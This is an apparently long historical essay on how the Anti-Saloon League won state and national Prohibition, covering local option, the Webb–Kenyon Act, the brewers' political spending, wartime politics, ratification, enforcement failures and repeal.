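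Drys also lost statewide votes, some of them late in the campaign. Voters rejected prohibition in California and Vermont in 1916, in Ohio in 1917 and in Missouri in 1918. Iowa's legislature had passed a ban in 1915, but in 1917 the state's voters refused, by roughly 1,000 votes, to put prohibition into the state constitution. Some of them may have thought the existing law was enough. Even so, Iowa's legislators had gone at least as far as the voters wanted, and perhaps a little further.

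In 1918, most Minnesotans who voted on a prohibition amendment supported it, but it failed because the rules required a majority of everyone who cast a ballot in the election. A voter who skipped the question therefore counted against it. Roberts (2001) examines such requirements as a separate influence on state prohibition. With the same level of support, the League could win in one state and lose in another because the states had different rules for amending their constitutions.

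### Who turned out to vote

Michael Lewis studied how counties voted in the statewide prohibition referendums held between 1907 and 1919. According to the abstract reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Lewis on Prohibition Referenda, 1907-1919* (2008), he used regression analysis to relate the results to each county's urban, immigrant and ritualistic church populations, its distance from saloons, and whether it had alcohol producers. Access to saloons and the shares of immigrants and ritualistic church members mattered most. Lewis found that these factors worked mainly by changing how many wet voters turned out, whereas earlier historians had emphasized that local victories kept dry voters enthusiastic.

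Turnout can decide such a vote without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a state has 4,500 drys and 5,500 wets for every 10,000 eligible voters. If 80 percent of the drys vote but only 60 percent of the wets do, prohibition wins 3,600 to 3,300. If 80 percent of the wets vote too, it loses 3,600 to 4,400.

A saloon gave wet voters a place to meet and an owner with a strong interest in getting them to the polls. By closing a county's saloons, the League's local campaigns might have weakened the wet side there when the whole state voted a few years later. But counties often had no saloon nearby because few people there wanted one, and Lewis's comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations. County totals also cannot show how any particular group voted.

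Where saloons were still open, wets could organize as thoroughly as drys. The Sangamon County Historical Society's *Prohibition referendums in Sangamon County, 1908-17* describes an Illinois local option contest in which both sides stationed workers outside every polling place to check off arriving voters on printed lists of those eligible. Women voted for the first time in one of the county's local option contests, and the total vote was double that of 1910. The wets won by 12,161 to 8,209. Men favored saloons by almost two to one, while women favored them by only 4,576 to 4,301.

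### Did modest demands build a stronger movement?

The political scientist Ann-Marie Szymanski thinks the League's strategy made a large difference. Her *Pathways to Prohibition* (2003) compares the movement after 1900 with the prohibitionists of the 1880s, who had largely skipped the local stage and asked for statewide bans at once. According to Poelmans and Taylor, three quarters of the state and territorial legislatures debated statewide prohibition in that decade, but only six states passed constitutional amendments. Iowa's supreme court threw out the state's amendment on a technicality, and voters in Rhode Island and South Dakota soon rescinded theirs.

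Szymanski calls the later approach "local gradualism". Someone who would not support a statewide ban might well help close the saloons in one town. After working on that campaign, and often winning it, they were easier to recruit for a county vote and later a state vote. Legal changes also helped, because legislatures had given localities much of their power over liquor licenses and courts had come to accept this. Her argument is therefore partly about circumstances. A 2004 review of the book likewise concludes that success required both a flexible local strategy and good conditions for turning local gains into national ones.

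The most serious objection is that local option could satisfy people who might otherwise have demanded more. Poelmans, Dove and colleagues (2022), in *Factors influencing the timing and type of state-level alcohol prohibitions*, analyzed seventy years of state laws. Poelmans and Taylor report from that analysis that local option tended to replace a statewide ban rather than lead to one. In many states where a statewide ban had failed, legislators passed local option as a compromise, and wets accepted it because they preferred losing some counties to losing the whole state. Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, New York and Illinois, all large beer producers, adopted such laws at some point. By the League's own count, more than half of American counties were dry in 1906, when only three states were.

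Andrews and Seguin also found no sign that states with more dry counties were more likely to ban liquor statewide. This was a direct test of the League's theory and did not support it, but it covered only 44 states and the margin of error was several times the size of the estimate, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Poelmans and colleagues found that states were more likely to go dry when nearby states had done so. Andrews and Seguin did not find this, perhaps because their data begin in 1890 and miss the wave of state bans in the 1850s.

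Local option could also have helped the League in states that never passed a statewide ban, since lawmakers from dry counties could still vote for a national one. A statistical test based only on state bans would miss any such effect and count Illinois as a failure of gradualism.

On balance the evidence suggests that public opinion largely determined where dry laws could pass, while the League influenced when voters got to decide and what they were asked. An early, modest law seems to help or hinder a stronger one depending on what it does to its opponents. Local option closed saloons, and so removed some of the people who would have fought the next ban. A law that only requires AI companies to publish safety plans leaves them with as much money and as many lobbyists as before.

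## From dry states to the Eighteenth Amendment, 1913–1919

A dry state could close its saloons, but until 1913 it could do little about liquor that arrived by train. The League needed a federal law to make its state laws work. Congress passed one in March 1913, over the president's veto, and by the end of that year the League was asking Congress for a constitutional amendment.

### Liquor by rail

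The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. In 1890 the Supreme Court ruled that, without Congress's permission, a state could not ban the sale of liquor shipped from another state and still in its "original package." A brewer in a wet state could therefore ship sealed kegs into a dry one and have an agent sell them there. *The Present Status of the Webb-Kenyon Act*, a law review article of the period, explained that this made it possible to evade state bans.

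Congress responded the same year with the Wilson Act, which made imported liquor subject to state law once it arrived. But in 1898 the Court ruled that a shipment arrived only when it reached the buyer. A dry state could therefore stop dealers from reselling imported whiskey but not residents from ordering it by mail.

Railroads made this trade practical on a large scale. Woodward-Burns points out that the South and West, where the drys won most of their state bans, had built lines to Midwestern hubs full of breweries and distilleries. Those businesses, he notes, used the lines to ship liquor back. In *Shaping the Eighteenth Amendment*, the historian Richard Hamm argues that federal policies repeatedly caused such crises in dry states, and that prohibitionists changed their ideas about law as they tried to deal with these crises.

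Mail-order liquor also gave the League an argument that could appeal to people who did not want national prohibition. A congressman might think a ban foolish and still believe a state that had voted for one should be able to enforce it.

### The Webb–Kenyon Act

The Webb–Kenyon Act of 1913 prohibited shipping liquor into a state if anyone involved intended to receive, possess, sell or use it in violation of that state's law. Congress was using its power over commerce to strengthen state laws, the opposite of preemption. President William Howard Taft vetoed the bill because he thought it handed that power to the states. The Senate overrode the veto the same day, February 28, by 63 votes to 21, and the House did so the next day.

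The act barred only shipments that broke the receiving state's own law. Kentucky's courts held that state law let residents bring in liquor for personal use, so the Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that Webb–Kenyon did not stop such shipments there. West Virginia amended its law that year to ban receiving liquor from a carrier for any purpose.

West Virginia had persuaded a state court to order a railroad and an express company to stop carrying illegal liquor from Maryland. The Clark Distilling Company, which had been constantly shipping to customers it solicited in West Virginia, sued to make the carriers take its goods. Wayne Wheeler, the League's attorney, helped argue the state's side, and the attorneys general of 15 other states filed a brief in support.

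The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both laws on January 8, 1917, in *Clark Distilling Company v. Western Maryland Railway Company*, with two justices dissenting. The distiller had argued that Congress could not let the rules for interstate commerce vary with each state's laws. The Court answered that Congress could have banned all interstate shipments of liquor, so it could also ban only those that broke state law. It answered the objection that states might next gain control over trade in everything else by saying that liquor was an exceptional subject.

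Some opponents of national prohibition welcomed the ruling, since dry states could now enforce their own laws and might not need an amendment. But Congress went further in 1917 with the Reed Amendment, which added federal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 4*. Brewers said they approved of this "bone-dry" law because its severity would turn dry states wet again. *Government by the Brewers?*, a hostile 1918 pamphlet by Adolph Keitel, a former investor in breweries, dismissed this as sour grapes.

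### Why the League asked for an amendment

For decades, drys in Congress had mostly sought control over liquor shipments. Woodward-Burns counts 23 constitutional amendments proposed between 1876 and 1914 that would have given Congress explicit power over the interstate liquor trade, and only 11 aimed at manufacturing. An amendment covering interstate trade would have protected laws such as Webb–Kenyon from the courts.

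The League proposed a constitutional amendment less than ten months after the new act passed. This suggests that mail-order liquor was not its only concern, since otherwise it would have made sense to wait and see whether the act worked. Woodward-Burns cites the political scientist James Morone, who thinks the successful veto override, rather than any failure to enforce the act, emboldened the League to propose an amendment so soon. The League had just seen two thirds of both houses vote its way on the override, and sending an amendment to the states takes the same share.

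But the two votes were not equivalent. A member from New York could vote for Webb–Kenyon without closing a single bar in New York.

On December 10, 1913, more than 4,000 League supporters marched down Pennsylvania Avenue singing temperance songs, according to the Westerville History Museum's *The March to National Prohibition*. Representative Richmond Hobson of Alabama and Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas met them on the Capitol steps. Purley Baker, the League's national superintendent, gave each man a copy of the proposed amendment, which both introduced.

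The League then organized pressure on members of Congress from their own districts. Wheeler later recalled that its Washington and state headquarters asked supporters for letters, telegrams and petitions, which arrived by the tens of thousands, "burying Congress like an avalanche." Early in 1914, about 20,000 speakers, mostly volunteers, began addressing any gathering that would have them, and the League later doubled its forces. At times its printing plant at Westerville ran around the clock in three shifts.

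These are a lobbyist's recollections of his own campaign, and the numbers are smaller than "avalanche" suggests. Fifty thousand letters divided evenly among the 531 members of Congress come to fewer than a hundred each. The letters would have mattered more in a close district where the member knew that the League had the names and addresses of many other dry voters.

### The vote of December 1914

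The House debated Hobson's resolution for ten hours on December 22, 1914. In a speech he had given versions of many times before, Hobson told the House that the purpose was "to destroy the agency that debauches the youth of the land" (Hobson, 1914, *Richmond P. Hobson argues for prohibition*). The resolution banned making liquor for sale but left people free to make it for themselves.

A majority of the House members who voted supported the resolution. *Alcohol* (2014), an article marking the debate's centenary, gives the tally as 197 to 190, although newspapers at the time reported 189 votes against. On either count the resolution needed 258 votes, and *Amendment Defeated*, a newspaper account, reported that it fell 61 short. Its supporters were 114 Democrats, 68 Republicans and 15 members of various Progressive groups. The Democratic and Republican leaders in the House both opposed it.

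The drys treated the result as a success. *Nation Leader of W. C. T. U. On the Victory* reported the reaction of the head of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, who claimed, among other signs of progress, that three quarters of the country's area was already dry. Measuring by area exaggerated the drys' progress, because wet voters were concentrated in cities.

The Commoner's *Record Vote on the Hobson Bill*, published in January 1915, listed members' votes by state and party. It used a tally by the Methodist church's temperance society, which the newspaper had checked against the *Congressional Record* because early reports had been unfair to some members. Voters could now look up their congressman's vote, and the League knew roughly how many seats it still had to win.

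The museum credits the League's campaign with dry gains in the elections of November 1914. Those gains could not have affected the December vote, because the outgoing Congress was still sitting.

### What the brewers spent

The liquor trade had practiced pressure politics longer than the League had. *Wet Businessmen vs. Prohibition* traces its methods to the 1850s, when sellers fought an earlier wave of state bans. The United States Brewers' Association was founded in 1862. At its 1867 convention, according to Infoplease, it threatened to oppose any candidate, of any party, who favored total abstinence.

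Brewers funded their political work with a charge on each barrel they produced. Members of the national association paid between half a cent and one cent a barrel. In 1913 they agreed to add three cents a barrel for five years, once companies producing 25 million barrels had signed. State associations charged much more. Twenty cents a barrel was not unusual, Texas brewers paid 65 cents, and the treasurer of the brewers' political committee in Nebraska said companies there had paid between 65 cents and $1.10 for eight years.

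The national association's largest known annual deposit was $1.4 million, in 1914. At three and a half cents a barrel, that would have taken payments on 40 million barrels, about two thirds of the country's output by Infoplease's estimate. Distillers were supposed to give half as much as the brewers. Saloonkeepers also contributed, partly by withholding a small percentage of their payments for furniture, glassware or groceries and telling suppliers that they would lose a customer under prohibition. Keitel describes the brewers doing the same.

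Infoplease's history, written from the suffrage campaigners' side, puts the liquor trade's total political spending at $4 million to $10 million a year. The upper end assumes that the twenty-cent state charge applied to all 40 million barrels, which nobody has established. A better estimate is difficult because the brewers' national association kept no minutes and regularly destroyed its check stubs.

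The brewers had another reason for secrecy. In October 1913 Percy Andreae, who had built their organization in Ohio, told the national association at a closed meeting in Atlantic City that contributions and favors to politicians were no longer enough. He wanted blocs of voters who would punish a party that defied the trade, much as the League's voters did, and he wanted to organize them in groups that looked like independent citizens' movements. He asked for a free hand because, he said, the plan would suffer if several hundred brewers knew the details.

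One of these groups was the National Association of Commerce and Labor, which Andreae led. It presented itself as a business organization, spent $46,000 a year on salaries and employed mostly former state legislators. Others included home rule societies, personal liberty leagues and a Texas farmers' union whose leaders distributed publicity for whoever paid. Brewers also opposed women's suffrage because they expected women to vote dry. But in January 1914 the secretary of their national association wrote that it was trying to avoid any visible connection with that fight.

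The brewers' money may have kept some states from going dry, but it did not reliably buy results. In June 1914 the Iowa brewers' attorney congratulated Andreae that both parties had nominated candidates who suited the trade, and predicted that another campaign or two would let the brewers dictate the state's liquor laws. Iowa's legislature passed statewide prohibition the following year. In November 1914, the year of the $1.4 million deposit, Ohio voters rejected prohibition and abolished county local option, but voters in four other states chose to go dry.

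Brewers and distillers also blamed each other. Brewers promoted beer as a temperance drink and invited the public to direct its anger at whiskey. Keitel replied that distillers did not own saloons and rarely sold to them directly, whereas brewers controlled most of the places people complained about. He added that many brewery directors and stockholders sold whiskey themselves. Drys could use both sides' accusations, because a voter who believed that whiskey was the dangerous drink and that the brewers' saloons were the source of crime had little reason to spare either industry.

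### The brewers' letters become public

In January 1915 the attorney general of Texas sued seven breweries for breaking antitrust law and using corporate money in elections. The San Antonio Express (1915) reported that the suit grew out of an earlier case against the Texas Business Men's Association and that the state planned to introduce about 17,000 letters. When the case came to court a year later, the evidence ran to 25,000 pages and weighed five hundred pounds, according to the historian Maureen Ogle's *First Draft Follies* (2009).

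There was no full trial. Six of the breweries gave up their charters, accepted an order to stop the practices and agreed to a $276,000 fine. They may have hoped to keep their correspondence private, but the attorney general put all of it into the public record. A few months later an anonymous member of the League paid to print the evidence in two volumes totaling 1,600 pages.

A federal investigation in Pennsylvania followed almost immediately. The prosecutor, Lowry Humes, was a Democrat who blamed brewers' money for his party's defeat in the 1914 Senate race, and he leaked freely to newspapers. Ogle says that the state's prohibitionists organized the stacks of seemingly spontaneous letters that citizens sent to Humes's office about liquor money in politics.

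Hugh Fox, secretary of the brewers' national association, refused to produce its records and said his staff destroyed the files every month. The judge jailed him for contempt. Investigators then announced that they had found fifty-five drawers of files marked "confidential". In March 1916 a grand jury indicted the association and 73 breweries on 101 counts of violating the federal law on corrupt election practices. They declined to contest the charges and paid fines that Ogle puts at $100,000. Infoplease gives the figure as a million dollars, but Ogle's is probably safer because she worked from newspaper reports of the case.

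Like the League, the brewers had raised money for political fights, tracked politicians and threatened them with blocs of voters. Ogle argues that the difference in these cases was a legal technicality. The law barred corporations from such spending, and the brewers acted through corporations, while the League had never incorporated. This argument is persuasive about the law but perhaps too generous to the brewers otherwise, because they hid behind a farmers' union while the League published its demands under its own name.

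Hiding the source of the brewers' money had made it more useful, because legislators might take a merchants' league funded by brewers for a real group of merchants. It also made disclosure more damaging. Once the funding was exposed, a dry speaker could ask whether brewers should choose the state's officials, without having to persuade the audience that beer was harmful. *Shall the Liquor Conspiracy Longer Dominate Texas?* (1916), written by a dry editor and published in Bob Shuler's Free Lance, said that thousands of honorable opponents of prohibition had joined the protest against the brewers' control of Texas politics.

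An editor raising money for a new dry magazine had a motive to say so. Texas did go dry in 1918, by an act of its legislature, but Pennsylvania never passed a statewide ban, and California's voters rejected prohibition in November 1916, after both scandals. Exposure seems to have helped the drys most by giving already wavering politicians a respectable reason to break with the liquor trade.

### Congress approves the amendment

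Ohio State University credits the League and its allies with electing, in November 1916, the two thirds of both houses needed to propose a prohibition amendment. The outgoing Congress was already moving toward prohibition. In December its House Judiciary Committee recommended an amendment, according to a Nevada Appeal report at the time, but the full House did not vote on it. At the end of February 1917, more than a month before the United States declared war on Germany, the House voted roughly two to one to ban liquor sales in the District of Columbia.

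The new Congress took up the amendment that summer. The table gives the votes on it, with the 1914 vote for comparison. The last column shows how far each vote was from two thirds of the members voting.

| Vote | For | Against | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, December 22, 1914 | 197 | 190 | 258 | 61 short |
| Senate, August 1, 1917 | 65 | 20 | 57 | 8 to spare |
| House, December 17, 1917 | 282 | 128 | 274 | 8 to spare |
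| Senate, December 18, 1917, on the House's version | 47 | 8 | 37 | 10 to spare |

The House vote was the closest in proportion to its size. If nine supporters had changed sides, the resolution would have failed. The Commoner's *Prohibition Amendment Submitted to States* reported that both sides predicted victory all day and that the wets conceded only when the clerk reached the last few names. The 1916 elections brought the League close enough to win, but they probably hadn't settled the matter, since some members must still have been undecided, or at least hard to read, a year later.

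Democrats voted 141 to 64 for the amendment and Republicans 137 to 62, which is 69 percent in favor in each party. The League's founders had refused to start a party twenty-four years earlier, and the League now had about equal support in both major ones. A Republican or Democratic party organization could hardly campaign against an amendment that two thirds of its own congressmen had supported.

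### War, grain and German beer

The war gave the drys a practical argument, because brewers and distillers used grain that could feed soldiers and allies. It also gave them a moral one. According to Ohio State University, mobilization called for sacrifice, and the drys quickly appealed to patriotism.

One weakness of the grain argument was that the amendment would take effect only a year after ratification, too late to help with that winter's bread. The government could save grain much sooner by regulation. According to Keitel, President Woodrow Wilson ordered brewers to cut their grain use to about 70 percent of its former volume and limited most beer to 2.75 percent alcohol by weight. A committee of the War Trade Board, a wartime federal agency, favored reducing beer production but advised against banning beer by decree. It thought the losses and irritation would outweigh the gain, and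 that complete prohibition should come from deliberate legislation.

Hostility to Germans probably did more for the amendment. Many leading brewers came from German families, and for years they had cultivated German-American voters. The German-American Alliance, which held a charter from Congress, claimed 2.5 million members in 1911. Infoplease reports that brewers helped pay its organizers in several states, revived its national newspaper and paid the rent when it opened a Washington office in 1914. The liquor trade's campaign managers gave the Alliance's state political committees lists of candidates to support. In Texas, an Alliance official claimed that getting people to pay the poll tax required for voting had gained the wets 70,000 votes.

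The Alliance was an impressive network of wet voters, but after the United States entered the war in April 1917, it linked the brewers to the enemy. Congress voted unanimously to revoke its charter in 1918. Infoplease, though unsympathetic to the organization, acknowledges that most members probably knew nothing of its illegal political activity.

League speakers exploited the connection. The Daily Beast's *The Great Beer Conspiracy to Overthrow the US* quotes Wheeler as saying that brewers "put beer before country and liquor before loyalty". Senator Wesley Jones of Washington told a League rally in 1918 that daily beer drinking largely explained German brutality.

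In September 1918 the Senate ordered an investigation, led by Senator Lee Overman of North Carolina, of the brewers' politics and their alleged work for Germany. Newspapers had just reported that brewers helped to finance the purchase of the *Washington Times*. Investigators seized tons of documents, and the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Brewing and liquor interests and German and Bolshevik propaganda* (1919) set out the findings. It accused the brewers of controlling primaries and elections, paying well-known writers and making newspapers print the trade's articles in return for advertising. It also described a group of twelve or fifteen brewers as unpatriotic and pro-German.

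The evidence for secret political spending was much better than the evidence for disloyalty. The Daily Beast concludes that the truth of the wider accusations remains largely unknown, partly because the subcommittee lost interest in Germans after the armistice of November 1918 and turned to Bolsheviks. Congress had approved the amendment nine months before the inquiry began, so the inquiry could not have influenced that vote, but it could have affected the states, most of which had yet to vote on ratification.

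### Thirty-six states

Congress gave the states seven years to ratify, and they did so in thirteen months. Mississippi acted first, in January 1918, and fourteen other states followed that year. Another twenty-one ratified between January 2 and January 16, 1919, when Nebraska completed the required thirty-six. So many ratified that month because most legislatures met only every second year, starting in January of odd-numbered years. Forty-six of the forty-eight states eventually ratified, while Connecticut and Rhode Island refused.

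The state campaigns had brought the League most of the way to the thirty-six ratifications it needed. Thirty-two states had statewide bans by then, so the League needed at least four states where it had never won a statewide ban or had not kept one. Twenty-nine of the thirty-two were among the first thirty-six states to ratify. The other seven to ratify were California, Delaware, Illinois, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland and Massachusetts.

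Maryland is the most surprising of these, because its legislature had defeated the League many times over the years. A federal amendment may have been easier to support there because it did not look like one part of the state interfering with another. Maryland ratified in February 1918, so wartime feeling may also have helped.

Some legislatures went further than their voters. Missouri's voters rejected statewide prohibition in November 1918, but its legislature ratified the national amendment ten weeks later. California's and Vermont's legislatures also ratified it, although voters in both states had rejected statewide bans in 1916. In Ohio, opponents petitioned for a referendum on the legislature's ratification, and voters narrowly rejected the amendment in November 1919. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that the referendum did not count, because the Constitution left the decision to the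 legislature.

Ratification by state legislatures suited the League, which had lost several statewide referendums. Rural districts often had more seats than their population justified, which gave dry voters extra weight in many legislatures. It also helped that Nevada's ratification counted as much as New York's, although New York had roughly a hundred times as many people. Woodward-Burns's view that most voters did not want a nationwide ban is hard to prove because there was no national referendum, but the votes in Missouri and Ohio suggest it is correct.

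### What the League could not have done without

The federal income tax removed one serious objection to prohibition. Before 1913, taxes on alcohol supplied roughly a third of federal revenue, and a congressman who voted to end the trade had to explain how the government would replace the money. The Sixteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in February 1913, allowed Congress to tax incomes without dividing the burden among the states by population.

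This explanation fits the final votes better than the early ones. At first few people paid the income tax, and it raised much less than liquor taxes did, yet 197 members voted for the amendment in 1914. By 1918, because of wartime rates, taxes on incomes and profits raised several times as much as liquor taxes, so losing the liquor revenue mattered less. Local governments also became less dependent on liquor taxes once saloons closed, and this weakened one of the wets' main arguments in later votes, according to a research summary published by Grantome.

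A new source of revenue made prohibition affordable but did not create support for it, which historians attribute to the drys' strategy and the politics of the period. *Reexamining the Prohibition Amendment* (Rorabaugh 1996), a review of Hamm's book, emphasizes the step-by-step demands that drys adopted after 1900, partly by learning from the liquor lobby. Officials and courts could grant some of these demands without a new statute. Rorabaugh also thinks the drys needed the reforming mood of the time, when many Americans wanted government to correct social evils and drys generally supported other popular reforms. Szymanski puts more weight on the local campaigns.

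The main disagreement is over how much World War I mattered. According to Humanities, national Prohibition would probably never have come about without the war. Ohio State University describes prohibition as already widely popular before the United States entered the war, and mobilization as a boost.

The votes before April 1917 support Ohio State University's account up to a point. Twenty-three states had gone dry by the end of 1916, and the House had voted about two to one for a dry capital. But it was easier for members to vote to close Washington's saloons than those in their own districts, and the amendment passed the House in December 1917 with only eight votes to spare. Eight months of war, with brewers under suspicion and grain in short supply, very likely swayed at least nine members.

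Without the war, the League would probably have lost narrowly in 1917 and tried again after the next election. It had some reason to hurry, because the 1920 census was due to give the growing cities more seats in the House. But Congress failed to agree on how to redistribute seats after that census, so the old distribution lasted for the rest of the decade.

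## Enforcement and repeal, 1919–1933

The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, which left Congress to decide whether the ban covered beer. The League was experienced at winning such votes, and in October 1919 it got Congress to include beer. After that, it depended on police, juries and drinkers to make the ban work, and most of them did not hold elected offices from which its voters could remove them.

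### Half of one percent

The *National Prohibition Act*, usually called the Volstead Act after Representative Andrew Volstead of Minnesota, treated any drink with 0.5 percent alcohol or more as intoxicating. Beer usually contains 4 to 5 percent. Wartime rules had allowed 2.75 percent, and Canada's prohibition laws allowed 2.5 percent.

According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate Overrides the President's Veto of the Volstead Act*, some members who had voted for the amendment assumed it would ban hard liquor but not beer and wine. Drys had long campaigned against "demon rum", a name for all distilled spirits. The encyclopedia article *National Prohibition Act (1919)* adds that brewers and winemakers thought they might escape the ban and even profit from the loss of their competitors.

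A low alcohol limit made prosecution simpler, since a chemist could measure alcohol but nobody could easily prove that a particular beer made people drunk. But the low limit was harder to defend to voters. During the 1920 primaries, Wayne Wheeler wrote that congressmen in many places admitted they could not argue that a drink with half a percent of alcohol was intoxicating in fact. He sent them written arguments to use in their districts. Bates quotes the letter in *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, a hostile article from 1930.

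Wheeler often claimed to have written the Act himself. He said he had combined a League committee's suggestions with his own draft, and that Congress made only minor changes. But in January 1920 he wrote to Volstead that "you did more work, many times over, than any man in Congress" (Eighmey 2013, *Andrew Volstead*). The Minnesota Historical Society's *National Prohibition Act (Volstead Act)* also treats Volstead as the author and credits him with moderating the League's demands, for instance by allowing medicinal alcohol and homemade cider.

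Wheeler's letter doesn't settle who wrote the bill. He was thanking Volstead, a useful ally, and compared him only with other members of Congress, so a lobbyist could have done more than any of them. Most likely the League supplied much of the draft and Volstead's committee revised it.

### Too few agents, and the wrong ones

The League already knew that a dry law could do little where the police disliked it. In 1910 antiliquor activists hired 23 private detectives to raid three illegal saloons in Newark, Ohio, because the city's police refused to enforce the county's ban. One detective killed a saloonkeeper, and a mob lynched him. *Dry Compulsions* (Szymanski, 1999) uses the raid to introduce a study of how states came to create their own enforcement agencies. State agencies suited the League, which had more influence in state capitals than over the police in wet cities.

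National Prohibition had the same weakness on a larger scale. The amendment gave enforcement powers to both Congress and the states, and Congress relied on the states to do much of the policing. Maryland still had no statewide dry law. New York passed one, but the first 4,000 arrests under it led to six convictions and no jail sentences, and the state repealed the law in 1923.

At one point the federal Prohibition Unit had 134 agents for Illinois, Iowa and part of Wisconsin. Chicago alone had 7,300 licensed liquor sellers in 1907.

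The U.S. Senate describes Congress as reluctant to pay for effective enforcement. The League's way of judging politicians probably made this worse, because a member could satisfy the League by voting for strict laws and still please taxpayers by keeping the enforcement budget small.

Congress also exempted prohibition agents from civil service examinations until 1927, so politicians could hand out the jobs as rewards. Bates reports that Wheeler picked the federal prohibition commissioner and thanked President Warren Harding for his "cooperation". Patronage could give the League something to trade for votes, which it had lacked in Maryland, but it was a poor way to choose law enforcement agents.

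Local police were no more reliable. In Philadelphia, where police inspectors earned $3,000 to $4,000 a year, three who were indicted had bank accounts of more than $40,000, $102,000 and $193,000.

In the year to June 1926, federal agents made about 160,000 seizures of brewing and distilling equipment, and courts convicted 37,000 people, according to Kyvig's *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979). Courts had convicted 22,000 in the law's first eighteen months, so the annual conviction rate was now about two and a half times as high. Kyvig takes the increase as a rough sign of growing disdain for the law. But Congress had more than doubled the enforcement budget by then, so some of the increase must reflect more policing.

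### Cherrington, Wheeler and beer

The League's leaders disagreed about what to do next. Ernest Cherrington wanted to teach people about the dangers of alcohol so that they would choose not to drink. Wheeler wanted to pressure law enforcement officials, as the League had pressured legislators. When Purley Baker, the national superintendent, died in 1924, Cherrington sought the job. The Westerville History Museum's *Post-Ratification* recounts how Wheeler maneuvered behind the scenes to get Francis Scott McBride, the Illinois superintendent, elected instead.

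Cherrington's plan would have been slow, and similar efforts had disappointed earlier temperance workers. But it addressed a problem that Wheeler's plan ignored. Someone who was ten when the states ratified the amendment could vote by 1930, and would have had few memories of saloons to weigh against the bootleggers.

Legalizing beer might also have helped keep public support. Eighmey found polite requests to return to the wartime limit of 2.75 percent among the hundreds of letters Volstead received. The League refused any such change, and had a serious reason to, since legal breweries would again have had the money and motive to fight for more. Volstead was still opposed in January 1933, when Congress was considering 3.2 percent beer. He laughed at the idea and told a reporter that its supporters were forgetting the "barflies and drunkard husbands".

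Punishing politicians who supported half-measures had helped the League in 1905, when it wanted a stricter law than Ohio had. In the 1920s, it was defending a law stricter than some of its own allies in Congress had expected, and moderates who only wanted beer legalized had nobody to vote for except the wets.

Penalties grew harsher. In Michigan, a fourth felony meant life in prison, and Bates counts three people sentenced to life for liquor offenses, including a mother of ten. The federal Jones Act of 1929 made liquor law violations felonies.

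The League could still end a political career. In 1926 both major-party candidates for senator from New York opposed Prohibition. The League and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union put up an independent Republican, Franklin Christman, against the sitting Republican, James Wadsworth. The Democrat, Robert Wagner, won by 116,000 votes, and Christman took 232,000, mostly in Republican counties upstate. Wadsworth would have kept his seat if slightly more than half of Christman's voters had chosen him instead.

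This gained the League no dry vote in the Senate, and it left Wadsworth, now an enemy, with time to campaign against it. Kyvig reports that he joined the main repeal group and, by his own count, gave 131 speeches for it over the next seven years.

### The wets organize

That group was the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, founded in 1918 by William Stayton, a former navy captain. It claimed 750,000 members by 1926, according to Kyvig's *Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (1920-53)*. Much of its strength came from a few very rich men. Dighe's *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist* credits du Pont, an industrialist, with turning it into a well-financed propaganda machine. The Westerville History Museum judges that it used the lobbying and media tactics that had worked for the drys.

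These men objected to crime and corruption, but also to federal power. Kyvig argues that many of them had great influence in their own communities and expected to lose it if Washington made the decisions. They also worried about higher taxes and regulation of their businesses.

Some opponents of Prohibition had once been drys. Henry Joy, a retired president of the Packard car company, had belonged to the League with his wife. He came to think the law unenforceable after learning that his servants were making wine and beer for everyone in the household except the two of them. Federal agents later searched his boathouse and took eleven bottles of beer from an elderly watchman. In 1927 Joy announced that he was leaving the Republican Party, his lifelong party, because it upheld Prohibition. The League had built its power on dry voters who were also willing to abandon their party over the issue.

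Drys had counted on women to protect the law. Volstead told the League in 1921 that women "will never consent" to the saloon's return. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a wealthy New York Republican, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had long defended dry laws as "home protection", and Sabin argued that repeal would protect families from the crime Prohibition had caused, according to the Independent Institute. Her group supported wets of either party, and in California's 1932 Senate race it endorsed a wet Republican over a dry Democrat. It had well over a million members by repeal, according to National Geographic (2020).

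### Conventions and the Depression

Thirteen states could block repeal, and the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who detested Prohibition, thought more than enough states were dry to keep it forever.

In February 1933 Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment and sent it to specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures. Voters chose the delegates, so in most states the election worked much like a referendum on repeal. Rural overrepresentation in the legislatures, which had helped the League in 1919, no longer mattered much. A group of wet lawyers led by Joseph Choate helped the states organize their conventions quickly. The thirty-sixth state ratified on December 5, less than ten months after Congress acted. Only South Carolina's convention voted no, though North Carolina's voters refused to hold one.

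Both the repeal groups and the politicians claimed credit for repeal. Jouett Shouse, president of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, complained on national radio that politicians had avoided the issue until repeal was popular. According to Kyvig, Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* thought the association had forced a repeal plank through the 1932 Democratic convention and sped up ratification by at least two years.

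The Great Depression gave opponents of Prohibition a much better opportunity. Income taxes had made it possible to do without liquor revenue, but income tax receipts fell as people lost their incomes. Governments at every level needed money, and taxes on legal alcohol could raise it without higher taxes on incomes or inheritances. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, note that very wealthy opponents of such taxes were among repeal's most generous supporters. By 1940, alcohol was bringing in about a billion dollars a year in federal, state and local taxes and license fees.

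The Depression cannot fully explain repeal, because discontent with Prohibition was widespread before the stock market crash of October 1929. But as late as March of that year, Congress had passed the Jones Act, which increased the penalties for violating Prohibition. Without the Depression, repeal would probably have come later, perhaps after a period of legal beer.

### What happened to drinking and deaths

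Prohibition appears to have reduced drinking, even though it was unpopular. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so researchers estimate them from deaths, arrests and hospital records. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered over several years to 60 or 70 percent of that level.

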